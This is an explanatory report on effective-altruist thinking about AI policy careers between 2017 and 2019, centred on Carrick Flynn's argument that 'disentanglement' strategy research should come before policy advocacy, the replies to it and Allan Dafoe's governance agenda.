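# Effective-altruist caution about AI policy careers and the "disentanglement" bottleneck, 2017 to 2019

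## Who worked on AI policy in effective altruism by mid-2017

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It has its own funders, career advisers and online forum. A typical EA argument is that an extra dollar probably does more good abroad than in a rich country, where poor people are far fewer and much harder to help, and where spending on them is already much higher. Benjamin Todd notes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that all countries together give under $200 billion a year in overseas development aid, while the United States spends $1.7 trillion on welfare.

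Longtermism applies similar reasoning across time, holding that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Allan Dafoe (2017), then a political scientist at Yale, presented one version of a common arithmetical argument for it at an EA conference in Boston. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10,000 trillion lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one ten-trillionth would then save about a thousand lives in expectation. Dafoe told his listeners not to take the figures too seriously, but they help explain why people in the movement could give so much weight to a small probability of disaster. In a survey he described in the same talk, the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, a category that included human extinction.

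### The three organisations

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought many people into the subject. *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* listed four research areas: macrostrategy (working out which considerations matter most for humanity's long-run prospects), the technical safety of AI, AI strategy, and biological risk. The institute expected to spend about £1.3 million on all four that year. Bostrom was advising "key actors in AI policy" and had addressed the chief executives of leading Chinese technology firms, while his colleague Sebastian Farquhar was working with the Finnish government on pandemics, existential risk and geoengineering. Dafoe, who also had a post at Yale, was a research associate at the institute and was helping to build its AI politics and policy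 group.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest EA-aligned funder of AI work. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it entered the field in 2015, when few other philanthropists were involved. A year later, Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the funder would make the subject a major priority because he thought it extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

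Open Philanthropy was concerned with what it called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on the AI's effects and doesn't specify what kind of system would produce them. In a talk to effective altruists, Daniel Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge of the area, gave as possible examples systems that automate science, systems that can do roughly anything a person can do, and systems that run companies or parts of government by themselves. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at at least 10%.

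Dewey divided the dangers into two kinds. Misalignment risks arise if powerful systems do not reliably do what their operators intend. Strategic risks arise from how governments and companies react to the prospect of such systems, such as by racing one another, striking pre-emptively, or using AI against the interests of most people. He was much more confident about what a funder could do for misalignment, because machine-learning departments already contained people with the right skills and a grant could put them to work. Of strategy, he said, "We're not really sure how to build this field." A strategist would need to know some geopolitics, some machine learning and some history of technology policy, and Dewey could find no discipline that trained people in all three.

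80,000 Hours, which in 2017 was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, advises people who want to do good through their work. Robert Wiblin, its director of research, wrote its profile of AI risk that year and placed the problem in the top tier of those 80,000 Hours recommended. He also judged that the field mainly lacked talent, since more and more money was available for research. If he was right, career advisers could help in a way that donors could not, by steering people into the field.

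### Strategy research and policy implementation

People in these organisations used the term "AI policy" loosely. Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme, drew the clearest distinction in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He defined AI strategy research as the study of how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical sides. He defined AI policy implementation as the practical work of carrying out policies through lobbying, communications, the allocation of funds, electoral politics, and jobs in government, companies and charities. In one of his examples, a strategy researcher asks whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, while an implementer gets the legislature to fund it.

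In an endnote Flynn quoted a draft by Dafoe, who split AI strategy into four clusters of research and explained them by comparison with building a new city:

- **Technical landscape.** The planners need to know their materials and constraints, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. For AI, Dafoe's group was trying to measure the capabilities of different countries and to understand what predicts innovation.
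- **Politics.** Developers, residents and businesses want different things from the city, and may hurt one another in pursuing them. The AI counterpart is the study of races between companies or states, and of ways for them to cooperate.
- **Governance.** Someone has to work out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and propose master plans on which the parties could converge. In Boston, Dafoe gave an extreme example from AI: the voting rules for whatever organisation will decide how to test and deploy a superintelligence.
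- **Policy.** Here people craft the actual policies that will build the city.

The two schemes do not quite match. Dafoe counted crafting policies as part of strategy, whereas Flynn's implementers start once there is already something to implement. Jade Leung, who commented on Flynn's draft, noticed a missing step between his two categories. She asked where policy research belonged, meaning the work of surveying and comparing mechanisms that might carry out a strategy, before anyone starts building alliances and negotiating. Flynn published her comment and conceded that the gap was important. The gap matters for judging the later advice to wait, because a person can study how a licensing scheme would work without lobbying for one.

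### How few people there were

The best contemporary figures on the size of the field come from Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, February 2017), which adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical research group in Berkeley. They spent $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme to reduce this risk. Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017 and called this a very loose guess.

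Total spending doubled in 2016, but strategy budgets rose by only about 20%. Farquhar counted just one large strategy centre in the world, at FHI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, had worked on AI for longer than most but was much smaller, and Dafoe's group at Yale relied mostly on people working for low salaries or none. Farquhar thought strategy lagged because nobody had specified the route into non-technical work as clearly as the route into technical work, where a student could take a doctorate in machine learning. He suggested that an existing university might set up a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy and policy.

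Headcounts are harder to find. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on making AI safe, including technical researchers. In July 2017, eight FHI staff reported on macrostrategy and AI strategy combined. One was an intern, another was about to leave for a doctorate, and two more were busy with books on wider subjects, Toby Ord on existential risk and Anders Sandberg on what he called grand futures. Dafoe compared the state of AI strategy to that of AI safety two years earlier, when only a handful of people thought about safety seriously and full-time. A few dozen is probably a generous estimate of how many people worked on AI policy and strategy worldwide.

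A much larger group, which Farquhar left out of his totals, worked on near-term AI policy. They studied driverless cars, drones, biased algorithms and the loss of jobs to automation. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage estimated that less than 10% of all AI policy work dealt specifically with the highly capable systems that might come later, and he inferred that the long-term questions were far more neglected. He also acknowledged that the line between near and long term was not very solid, since the supposedly distant issues might arrive sooner than many people expected.

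### The June 2017 guide

Brundage was a research fellow at FHI who had worked on energy policy in Washington and was finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University. He wrote the guide for 80,000 Hours, which FHI presented as an attempt to "expand the pipeline" into AI strategy after the slow growth that Farquhar had found. He defined AI policy broadly, as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI, so it included companies as well as governments, and both research and implementation.

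He described four main roles: research, work inside government or industry, advocacy, and recruiting other people. He favoured research for anyone with the experience to do it. He wrote that analysing strategy and developing workable solutions probably had more long-term value than advocacy, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote." He expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially critical for years.

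He still thought that people who understood the issues ought to take practitioners' positions in government, which he considered hugely influential. Since nobody could yet tell which office would matter most, he told would-be practitioners to build career capital (skills, credentials and contacts that make a person more useful later), aim for steadily higher posts in the executive or legislature, and move when political conditions changed. For Americans with technical doctorates, he suggested the American Association for the Advancement of Science's science and technology fellowships, which place scientists in Congress and federal agencies. He also considered jobs in state governments or small companies a way to gain experience, with some exceptions.

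Brundage recommended familiarity with many disciplines and deep expertise in at least one. He discussed AI, political science and public policy, law, economics, the other social sciences, philosophy, and security studies, and thought that people from security studies were under-represented. He advised newcomers to read about three AI papers a week, enough to hold a casual conversation with AI researchers at a conference without revealing that they were outsiders.

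The open questions show that the subject was still at an early stage. Some were fairly definite, such as whether AI systems would learn to find weaknesses in computer systems cheaply and more skilfully than humans, and whether they would help defenders on the same timescale. Another was which kinds of autonomous weapon were likely, and whether limits on them would merely push development towards less responsible parties. Others were so broad that it is hard to see what a finished answer would look like, such as how to encourage a cooperative spirit among the developers of dangerous systems, or what agreements between them anyone could enforce. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, who answered questions for an appendix, put that last group, on the safe deployment of very capable systems, among the three he most wanted answered. He thought that a smart and highly self-directed person could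 make progress on such questions alone, and that 50 to 500 hours was a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out.

Brundage also warned readers that they could do harm. Telling governments that machine intelligence would give them an advantage over their rivals, while saying too little about cooperation, might make an arms race more likely. Poor or sensational work could discredit the whole field.

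80,000 Hours released a podcast to go with the guide on 6 June 2017, under the title *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts*. Brundage was more guarded than the title. He said that researchers had a better idea than a few years before of what a good policy proposal would look like, but "we don't yet have anything super actionable." He thought governments should employ some people who understood AI, but he was unsure whether he wanted them to take the lead on the longer-term issues, since that might feed the arms race he hoped to avoid. The closest he came to a proposal was that AI developers would get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring. He offered this as an illustration and said twice that he had not worked it out. Somebody would have had to decide who did the monitoring and why the leading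 companies would agree to it. Leung later found this sort of policy research missing from Flynn's scheme.

Wiblin said he kept meeting very able people who wanted to work on AI policy, but few groups were hiring, and he asked what he should tell them. Brundage advised them to look widely, to take jobs in neighbouring fields if they had to, and to expect more openings soon. He recalled that about three years earlier some graduate students had stayed out of AI safety for fear that there would be no jobs, but the jobs had then appeared. Dafoe told an audience in Boston that the field needed "virtually every skill set", from administration to policy engagement and media strategy.

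Flynn published his post in late September, less than four months after the podcast. 80,000 Hours had told its readers in June that the world desperately needed them. Flynn also wrote that people who wanted to work in the area were wanted there, but he judged that a large majority of them, "even extremely talented people", would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term, because the research was stuck and the institutions were too small to take them in. He and Brundage worked at the same Oxford institute. Flynn had commented on drafts of Brundage's guide, and Brundage commented on drafts of Flynn's post.

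## The September 2017 argument for strategy research before policy

On 27 September 2017 Flynn, who had handled recruitment at FHI for more than a year, posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* to the EA Forum. He wrote for readers who already accepted that the subject was important. He described the post as his current best guess and said he spoke for himself, not the institute. Twelve people, including Dafoe and Karnofsky, had commented on drafts, and Flynn recorded several of their disagreements in endnotes.

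### Disentanglement research

Flynn thought the main obstacle was that the field's questions were enormous, entangled with one another, and too poorly defined for an ordinary researcher to start work on. He used the term "disentanglement research" for sorting out ideas and questions in an area whose core concepts, questions and methods are still under-defined. He called this "a squishy made-up term" and meant to use it only in that post, but other people took it up. The EA Forum wiki entry *Disentanglement research* still gives his definition and credits him with coining the term.

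Flynn described disentanglement as a type of research that people do in many fields, like quantitative research or conceptual analysis. He compared AI strategy to fields such as quantum mechanics or welfare economics. AI strategy needed a lot of disentanglement because it was young. His list of tangled topics included whether advanced AI would leave power with one actor or several, how arms races develop and what might slow them, how openly researchers should publish, and how to design institutions to govern very capable systems. Somebody also had to look for large questions that nobody had thought to ask. One reviewer told him the list was a poor sample of the important questions. Flynn disagreed, but the exchange suggests how unsettled the field was.

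Ben Garfinkel, another of the reviewers, gave the clearest example when he asked what the space of plausible "AI development scenarios" looks like and how their policy implications differ. At one extreme, AI improves steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did in the Industrial Revolution. At the other, a sudden breakthrough takes it from roughly its 2017 level to systems that outdo people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought the truth probably resembled neither. The economist Robin Hanson, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the engineer Eric Drexler, among others, had developed their own visions. They had found it hard to explain to one another exactly what they believed, partly because they relied on vague terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "recursive self-improvement". Garfinkel wanted a good taxonomy of scenarios, so that people could say that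 a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

The question of strict liability in Flynn's post shows why this matters. Under this rule, a developer pays for the accidents its system causes even if it took reasonable care. If AI improves gradually, there will be many small accidents for courts and insurers to learn from, and the prospect of paying will make developers more careful. If AI improves in one jump, the first serious accident may be far too large for any company to pay for, and the rule will deter very little. In intermediate cases, the rule's effect depends largely on whether the small accidents resemble the large ones. Legal skill alone can't settle the question, and forecasters can't say how likely each scenario is until somebody has described the scenarios clearly.

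Some issues, such as autonomous weapons and automated cyberattacks, were already arriving in 2017, while others would come only when AI could do most of what people do. Garfinkel raised the related and even harder question of whether researchers could cleanly separate the two groups, and whether the answer would be the same in every scenario.

Jade Leung suggested that a finished piece of disentanglement might be a conceptual model of one part of AI strategy, with its variables and the links between them, or an analysis of the pressures on a particular set of actors. It could also break one future scenario into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

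Flynn believed that very few people could do this well. He had tried and failed, and he had watched people he considered much smarter struggle with it. He came to think of it as a separate aptitude that did not reliably accompany other talents. He thought Nick Bostrom had it, and could recognise the quality of Bostrom's work as he could recognise a great novel, without knowing how anyone produced it. The only sign he knew of that someone would be good at disentanglement was that they had already done it, which made recruiting newcomers very hard. He advised people who were unsure to read around and pick a sticky problem, then work on it alone, a step for which an endnote admitted his best instruction was to "do magic", and send in the result if it went well.

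### How the research was supposed to lead to policy

Flynn cared about disentanglement because later work depended on it. Once somebody has untangled a question, other researchers can study its parts with ordinary methods. Their answers should then give the field a strategic direction and some concrete policy recommendations, which a large number of people can work to get adopted. Flynn compared these implementers to framers on a building site, who have to wait for the foundation. He put so much weight on finding a few more disentanglers because a little early progress could create work for dozens or hundreds of people later.

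Some specialists could help before the foundational research was finished. Flynn wanted people who knew Mandarin, Chinese politics or China's machine-learning researchers, and people who had worked at a high level in policy, diplomacy or defence. He also wanted forecasters, lawyers, quantitative social scientists, and scholars of international relations who had studied cooperation or the history of transformative technologies.

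There was some evidence for the first step in this chain, because Bostrom's writing had already produced questions that others could study. But Flynn gave no evidence for the step from answered questions to policy recommendations, only his expectation that the recommendations "should follow". They often don't, even when the question is well defined and the data are good. Economists have studied for decades what a minimum wage does to employment, yet they still disagree about where governments should set it.

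Some of Flynn's reviewers had similar doubts about how central disentanglement was, though none denied that it was a real type of research. He reported that they disagreed about how many concrete, well-defined questions remained unanswered and how much the answers would contribute to sound policy. If there were already many such questions, the field could have made progress by hiring competent people to work on them, and rare talent would have mattered less.

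FHI had to fill four operations posts within a few months, and other organisations had similar shortages. Flynn considered this lack of institutional capacity a smaller bottleneck than the research, but thought it slowed the research. A reviewer pointed out that the two problems were circular, because the field desperately needed new institutions to house strategy work but could not know which ones to build until it had answered more of the foundational questions.

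### Why hold back proposals?

Flynn reported, and agreed with, "a wide consensus in the community" that, aside from a few robust recommendations, it was important not to act or propose concrete policy prematurely. He cited no survey and named nobody, so the claim rests on his own knowledge of the people involved. It has some support from Brundage, who had written in June that there were few good proposals to promote, and from the commenter who argued hardest against waiting but accepted that the consensus existed. The community was very small, though, and Flynn knew it from inside one institute. His claim is probably a fair account of opinion around FHI and its funders, but it is weaker evidence about everyone in EA who had thought about AI.

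He thought nobody yet knew whether intellectual-property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether the government should spend more on AI research, or how it should regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators might well have asked these questions.

Flynn also distrusted the usual rules of thumb. In an endnote he listed positions for which he had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments. Openness, competition law, government regulation, campaigns against autonomous weapons and wide public attention to AI might all be bad. Invasive surveillance, more concentrated corporate power and weaker cyber security might be good. One possible argument for concentration is that a single dominant developer may be under less pressure to cut corners on safety than five that are racing each other. The people who made these arguments were exploring and did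 not firmly believe them, and Flynn found all of them counter-intuitive. But if even the direction of a policy's effect was in doubt, a problem now often called sign uncertainty, pushing harder for the policy could do more harm.

Flynn made exceptions for three things he thought governments could safely do: fund safety research, commit to a common good principle (roughly, that advanced AI should be developed for the benefit of everyone) and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that they might fund joint research projects between governments, in fairly neutral countries, with open membership. One reviewer warned him that even this short list could be controversial.

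In a comment that Flynn printed, Brundage said of the fourth suggestion that a big new international project might leak information and make AI more of a political issue than was wise. Governments could instead offer money or computing hardware to existing developers that opened themselves to inspection, though this would have its own drawbacks. He added that people "know" arms races are probably bad, but that there are many imaginable ways to avoid one and nobody knew which was best. His point also applies to the rest of the list. Avoiding an arms race and serving the common good are both goals, and only funding safety research comes close to something a legislature could vote on.

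#### Path dependence

Flynn's main reason for caution was path dependence, meaning that an early choice makes the alternatives harder to reach later. His examples were that a law is difficult to pass when people recently lobbied for and passed its exact opposite, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

An arms race is a better example of path dependence than a law. A legislature can amend or repeal a law it regrets, even if that embarrasses the lobbyists who asked for it and some companies have come to depend on it. A government that has frightened its rivals into an arms race cannot end the race by changing its mind, because the rivals now have their own programmes and fears. Path dependence is therefore a strong argument against urging a government to win a race for AI, but a much weaker one against proposing, say, a rule on who pays for accidents.

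Others in EA had made a similar argument. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel argued that when uncertainty is high, a movement often has reason to avoid or delay decisions it can't easily undo. Doing so preserves option value, which is the value of being able to choose later, when one knows more. Their examples concerned the EA movement itself, such as whether to give it an explicitly political brand, but the reasoning also applies to AI policy.

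#### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, offers a further argument for restraint. Flynn did not mention it in the post, although Bostrom and Sandberg were his colleagues. The paper is about groups whose members all mean well, disagree about whether some action would do good, and can each take it alone. In one example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish. If one of them decides that publishing would be best and goes ahead, the others' objections make no difference.

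The curse is that such groups act too often, even if every member is careful. Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so it does harm. Each actor's estimate of the value has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, and each acts if their estimate is above zero. A single actor will go wrong only if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If ten equally careful actors decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the tenth power, or about 0.18, so at least one will take the harmful action 82% of the time.

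The ten can reduce this risk by sharing their estimates and acting on the average. The error then shrinks to about a third of its former size, and they go wrong less than once in a thousand times. If they can't talk, each can act only on an estimate above about 1.12, which brings the risk for the whole group back down to 16%. If the action were good, with a true value of +1, at least one of the ten would still act more than 99% of the time. The paper's principle of conformity has the same effect as this higher threshold, because people who follow it become less willing to act alone in such situations, by enough to offset the curse.

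The 82% figure is right only if people err independently, but those concerned with AI policy in 2017 had read the same book and often talked to one another. If all ten had made the same error, the risk would have stayed at 16%. A researcher also cannot pass a law alone. A bill has to get past committees, votes and opponents, and where any one participant can block an action, the bias is reversed and good proposals tend to fail. The curse is a more serious worry for actions one person can take alone, such as convincing a defence ministry that AI will decide the next war, or starting an alarming public campaign.

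By 2018, 80,000 Hours was giving its readers a broader form of this warning. In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018), Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel argued that careless newcomers can do the most damage when they work on large, neglected problems, because setbacks to important work matter more and the first people in a small field do a lot to determine its reputation and who joins later. AI policy was a clear example of a small field working on an important problem.

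### When waiting pays

This reasoning shows that waiting can have benefits, but it doesn't show when they outweigh the drawbacks. The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a policy would be worth +10 if it turned out well and −10 if it turned out badly, and that it has a 0.6 chance of turning out well. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Suppose instead that one does some research first, which has probability *q* of revealing whether the policy is good or bad. If it does, one goes ahead only if the policy is good, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. If the research reveals nothing, one goes ahead anyway, and the expected value is still 2. The expected value of doing research first is therefore 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 4*q*. If the delay loses a share *d* of whatever the policy would have been worth, this becomes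 (1 − *d*)(2 + 4*q*).

| Chance that research reveals the answer (*q*) | Value of waiting if delay costs nothing | Waiting wins if delay loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | less than two thirds |
| 0.5 | 4 | less than half |
| 0.25 | 3 | less than a third |
| 0 | 2 | never |

If research is sure to settle the matter, waiting for it is worth losing more than half of the policy's value. If research has a one-in-four chance of settling it, waiting can still be right, but only if delay loses fairly little of that value. If research can't help, any delay is a loss, however uncertain the policy is. Uncertainty therefore justifies waiting only if research has a decent chance of reducing it in time.

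The model also explains why Flynn could make exceptions for a few recommendations. If the chance that the policy is good is 0.95 instead of 0.6, acting now is worth 9. Perfect research would raise this only to 9.5, so waiting is better only if the delay loses less than about 5% of the value. Someone who is already almost sure that funding safety research helps would therefore gain little by studying the question first.

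Flynn discussed both quantities but gave no numbers. He believed that more progress on the tangled questions would make strategy clearer, which implies a fairly high *q*. He did not know how long that progress would take, and he warned that if it was slow and AI developed quickly, there might be only a very narrow window in which to mobilise many people. In that case *d* could be high, unless the people were already in place.

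### What he told people to do

Flynn's career advice was meant to build a large community of people with skills in policy implementation, holding positions of influence, who could move quickly once the direction was clear. The post is easy to misread as an instruction to stay away from government, but Flynn thought government roles, especially in the American federal government, were worth pursuing even with a low chance of getting one. He also listed advising technology companies, lobbying, party politics, electoral campaigns and political staff work. Someone who followed the advice might become an expert lobbyist but would not yet lobby for most of the AI policies they could think of.

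Flynn advised this large group to do well in their studies, go to graduate school, take relevant internships and build career capital, and he referred them to Brundage's guide for details. The most useful subjects for implementation were policy, politics and international relations, quantitative social science, and law. He also urged them several times to stay close to EA by attending meet-ups and conferences and reading the forums and newsletters, even when this was inconvenient. He hoped that AI policy would become a sub-community whose members helped each other's careers. Staying close also had a practical purpose, because if a few strategy researchers were going to say when to act, people waiting in government would need to be in contact with them.

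By contrast, he asked proven disentanglers to contact him at once, even if they did not want to work at FHI or were reluctant to interrupt what they were doing. He said he could arrange remote work or refer them elsewhere. FHI had two posts open in AI macrostrategy, and applications closed on 29 September, two days after he published. He also asked people with the expertise on his list to get in touch. Borderline candidates, he said, might learn more first or apply for an internship, but he suggested that they send in a CV anyway, in case they had misjudged how they compared with other applicants.

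Experienced managers and administrators could be useful immediately, as could recent graduates with some proven drive, who might spend a few years in a junior operations role before choosing a career. Flynn had got into FHI this way about two years earlier, when he flew from the United States on four days' notice to be a temporary office manager for three weeks. One reviewer thought it unwise to present this as a model, because it could be awkward for everyone and bad for the institution if highly qualified people took junior administrative jobs in the hope of moving straight into research. Flynn more or less agreed, and told readers to treat operations as valuable work in its own right.

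Flynn tried hard to avoid discouraging everyone else. He told them that failing to get a job in the field soon was no indication of how much they could eventually contribute, and he regretted that the field was wasting their abilities. But he did not say when the bottleneck might clear or how they would recognise that it had. Someone who joined the civil service in 2018 on this advice could not have told from Flynn's post whether to expect a wait of two years or twenty.

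### Replies in the comments

The post drew 28 comments, most of them friendly. The fullest objection came from a commenter called klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of policymaking and agreed with most of what Flynn had written, including that early mistakes can be hard to correct. But klevanoff argued that path dependence also counts against delay. If AI strategists propose nothing, others who care less about rigour or human welfare will propose something, and will gain the reputation and contacts that bring later influence. "Inaction on the part of AI strategists will not mean an absence of policy", klevanoff wrote, but policy that has been given less thought.

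There was evidence that this had begun. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, and senior officials were carrying it out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had an AI programme and was hiring. Policymakers in Washington had paid little attention when AlphaGo, an AI system, beat leading players of the board game Go, but they noticed when Vladimir Putin spoke that September about the strategic importance of AI. Klevanoff thought it would help if officials first heard about AI as a matter of safety rather than military advantage. Public proposals would also attract critics, who would improve them for free. Research rarely becomes policy quickly, so there would be time to correct mistakes.

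Klevanoff was in effect adding a harm that the model leaves out. If acting now would prevent bad policies that others would adopt during the wait, waiting is worth (1 − *d*)(2 + 4*q*) − *c*, where *c* is the expected harm of those policies. If research has one chance in four of succeeding and delay otherwise loses nothing, waiting is worth 3 − *c*, and acting now is better once *c* exceeds 1, a tenth of the harm that a bad policy does in the example. But the assumption that acting now would prevent those policies is a demanding one, since a few dozen people with no agreed proposals might have spoken up in 2017 and changed nothing. Klevanoff asked only that people question the consensus and consider how much uncertainty they were willing to accept, not that they act immediately.

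Another commenter doubted that the research bottleneck would ever clear. Trying to foresee everything that could go wrong with a policy seemed similar to trying to foresee every problem with an AI system's design. The commenter suggested that it might be better to start with something, see what happened and adjust, since there was at least a better chance of correcting mistakes in policy, and some opportunities might last only one to five years.

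The same toy example can include this proposal. Suppose that after one acts, experience reveals a bad policy with probability *r*, and repealing it saves a share *s* of the harm. Acting now is then worth 2 + 4*rs*, which has the same form as the value of waiting, but without the loss from delay. If experience is as informative as research and repeal undoes all the damage, there is no reason to wait. The comparison depends heavily on *s*. If experience exposes a bad policy half the time and repeal saves half the harm, acting is worth 3, as much as waiting when *q* is 0.25 and delay costs nothing. If repeal saves only a tenth of the harm, acting is worth 2.2, and with the same *q*, waiting is better as long as delay loses less than about a quarter of the value. Flynn's belief in path dependence amounts to a belief that *s* is low. That is reasonable for an arms race but less so for a reporting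 requirement or a small grant programme, and he did not separate the two kinds of case.

A third commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, suspected that outsiders cannot understand the governments, companies and academic communities on which AI strategy depends by theorising about them. The commenter argued that if ten smart effective altruists drew up a tidy set of hypotheses about medicine, of the sort Leung had described, someone with years in the profession could refute it in minutes. The commenter suggested that strategists might do better to spend the waiting time inside institutions, or dealing with them on less important issues.

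This leads to much the same career advice as Flynn's, but for a different reason. Flynn saw a government job mainly as a position to hold until strategists elsewhere had worked out what to do, while the commenter saw it as a way to learn what to do. The objection seems right about questions such as which agency could enforce an inspection regime. It is less obviously right about Garfinkel's question, since no civil servant has experienced the arrival of transformative AI. Flynn had already conceded part of the objection by including high-level policy experience in his list of needed expertise.

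Politicians were already preparing for the effects of existing AI, above all on jobs, and thought general AI was more than twenty years away. A commenter suggested that people in government who worried about general AI should meanwhile work on the effects of existing AI, build their reputations there, and keep in touch with the people doing disentanglement research until the longer-term picture was clearer.

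Many readers could not tell what disentanglement research was. One had searched the websites of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the word, which Flynn had just coined, and found nothing. This reader reasonably asked for three examples of good work, each summarised in about a sentence, and a list of open questions. Flynn had praised Bostrom but had not used any of Bostrom's work to show what had been confused before it and clear afterwards. Another commenter said that the post had made the problem sound important and then put off nearly everyone who might have helped, and proposed a short essay test. Since Flynn believed that good disentanglement was easy to recognise, FHI could set a vague question, invite anyone to spend an afternoon on it, and read the best answers closely.

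An answer to a related question, apparently from Flynn himself, came nearest to giving examples. It compared disentanglement to very good analytic philosophy and to the work of mathematicians, theoretical physicists and model builders. It named Thomas Schelling on nuclear security, Ronald Coase in economics and perhaps Richard Feynman. Schelling turned the general fear of nuclear war into questions that others could analyse, such as what makes a threat credible, or whether both sides are safer if neither can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. He did so after several years working for the American government, which rather supports the commenter who wanted strategists to learn from inside.

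About three years later, a reader asked Flynn in the comments to reassess how far the disentanglement had progressed and whether there were now more openings in strategy and policy. The comments contain no answer. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", without a date or explanation. The only revision Flynn recorded in the text was a correction of some small mistakes on 29 September 2017, so it isn't possible to say which parts of the argument he gave up, or when.

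## What the strategy research produced, 2018 to 2023

Allan Dafoe had begun one large attempt at the disentangling Flynn wanted before Flynn published his post. He finished a first draft of a research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. By then he was directing the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a new group of almost a dozen people at FHI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said the agenda "systematizes the questions".

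### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) was meant to introduce researchers to potentially pivotal questions about extreme risks from AI. He asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading laboratory realises that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, strategy or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months, and to consider what the laboratory, governments and the public would need to know to get through this safely. Dafoe worried about four outcomes: totalitarian governments that nobody can dislodge, war between great powers, powerful AI systems that are not fully aligned with human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone gives up what they care about to keep competing.

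He sorted the questions into three clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. The draft that Flynn had quoted included a fourth cluster, policy, which the published agenda dropped. The agenda has 19 pages on the technical landscape, 14 on politics and only four on ideal governance, which covers the values, institutions and positive visions that people might agree on.

The agenda did untangle some questions. Dafoe began with Garfinkel's question of whether progress would be steady or sudden, because there is little point in studying the order in which capabilities arrive if most of the important ones arrive together. He then separated the possible mechanisms. Many tasks might depend on a single ability, so that achieving it means mastering them all. Or progress might need several inputs at once, and plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

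A footnote gives the second mechanism as a formula. Progress equals the smallest of three inputs, min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*), which might stand for algorithms, computing power and data. If *X* is 0 while *Y* and *Z* are both 1, raising *X* to 1 takes progress from 0 to 1 in one step. Dafoe called this an unjammed bottleneck. The previously unused supply of *Y* and *Z* is an "overhang". If *X* and *Y* are both 0, an advance in *X* alone changes nothing. Whether progress will be sudden is hard to investigate, but a researcher can try to estimate how much existing computing power a better algorithm could use. Flynn had hoped for this sort of conversion from a hard question to a more tractable one.

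Other questions stayed tangled. Dafoe considered a question more tractable if researchers could describe a well-defined way of studying it, tackle it in isolation, or answer it by establishing facts. He asked how far outsiders can observe whether an AI system is safe, which they would have to do under any inspection agreement. That question meets his criteria fairly well, since engineers can experiment on existing systems. He also asked how much it matters whether the leading developer has a large lead, is American or Chinese, or is run transparently. The answer depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, how rivals would react and what the leader would do with its power, so the question seems to meet none of the criteria. The question "What would we cooperate to build if we could?" is even broader.

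Dafoe did not rank the questions. He warned in the preface that readers should not expect strong advice about what to work on, and said this was deliberate, because the field needed a vast range of work and people should specialise. His simplest rule was to start with whatever questions grabbed them most. This was reasonable for people choosing a first project, but it left the field without an order in which to take up the questions. The agenda did a good part of the disentangling but, as one would expect of an agenda, little of the work that was supposed to follow. Dafoe also wrote in the agenda's abstract that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for policy guidance.

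### The case for strategy research in 2019

Ten months later, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson (2019) argued in *A case for strategy research* that work of this kind should have priority over every other kind of research on existential risk. They wrote for Convergence, a new organisation that intended to do such work. They defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and placed it between values research, which is about what the goal should be, and tactics research, which is about how to carry out a plan once there is one. In this scheme, how to divide resources between AI and other existential risks is a strategic question, and how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI is a tactical one.

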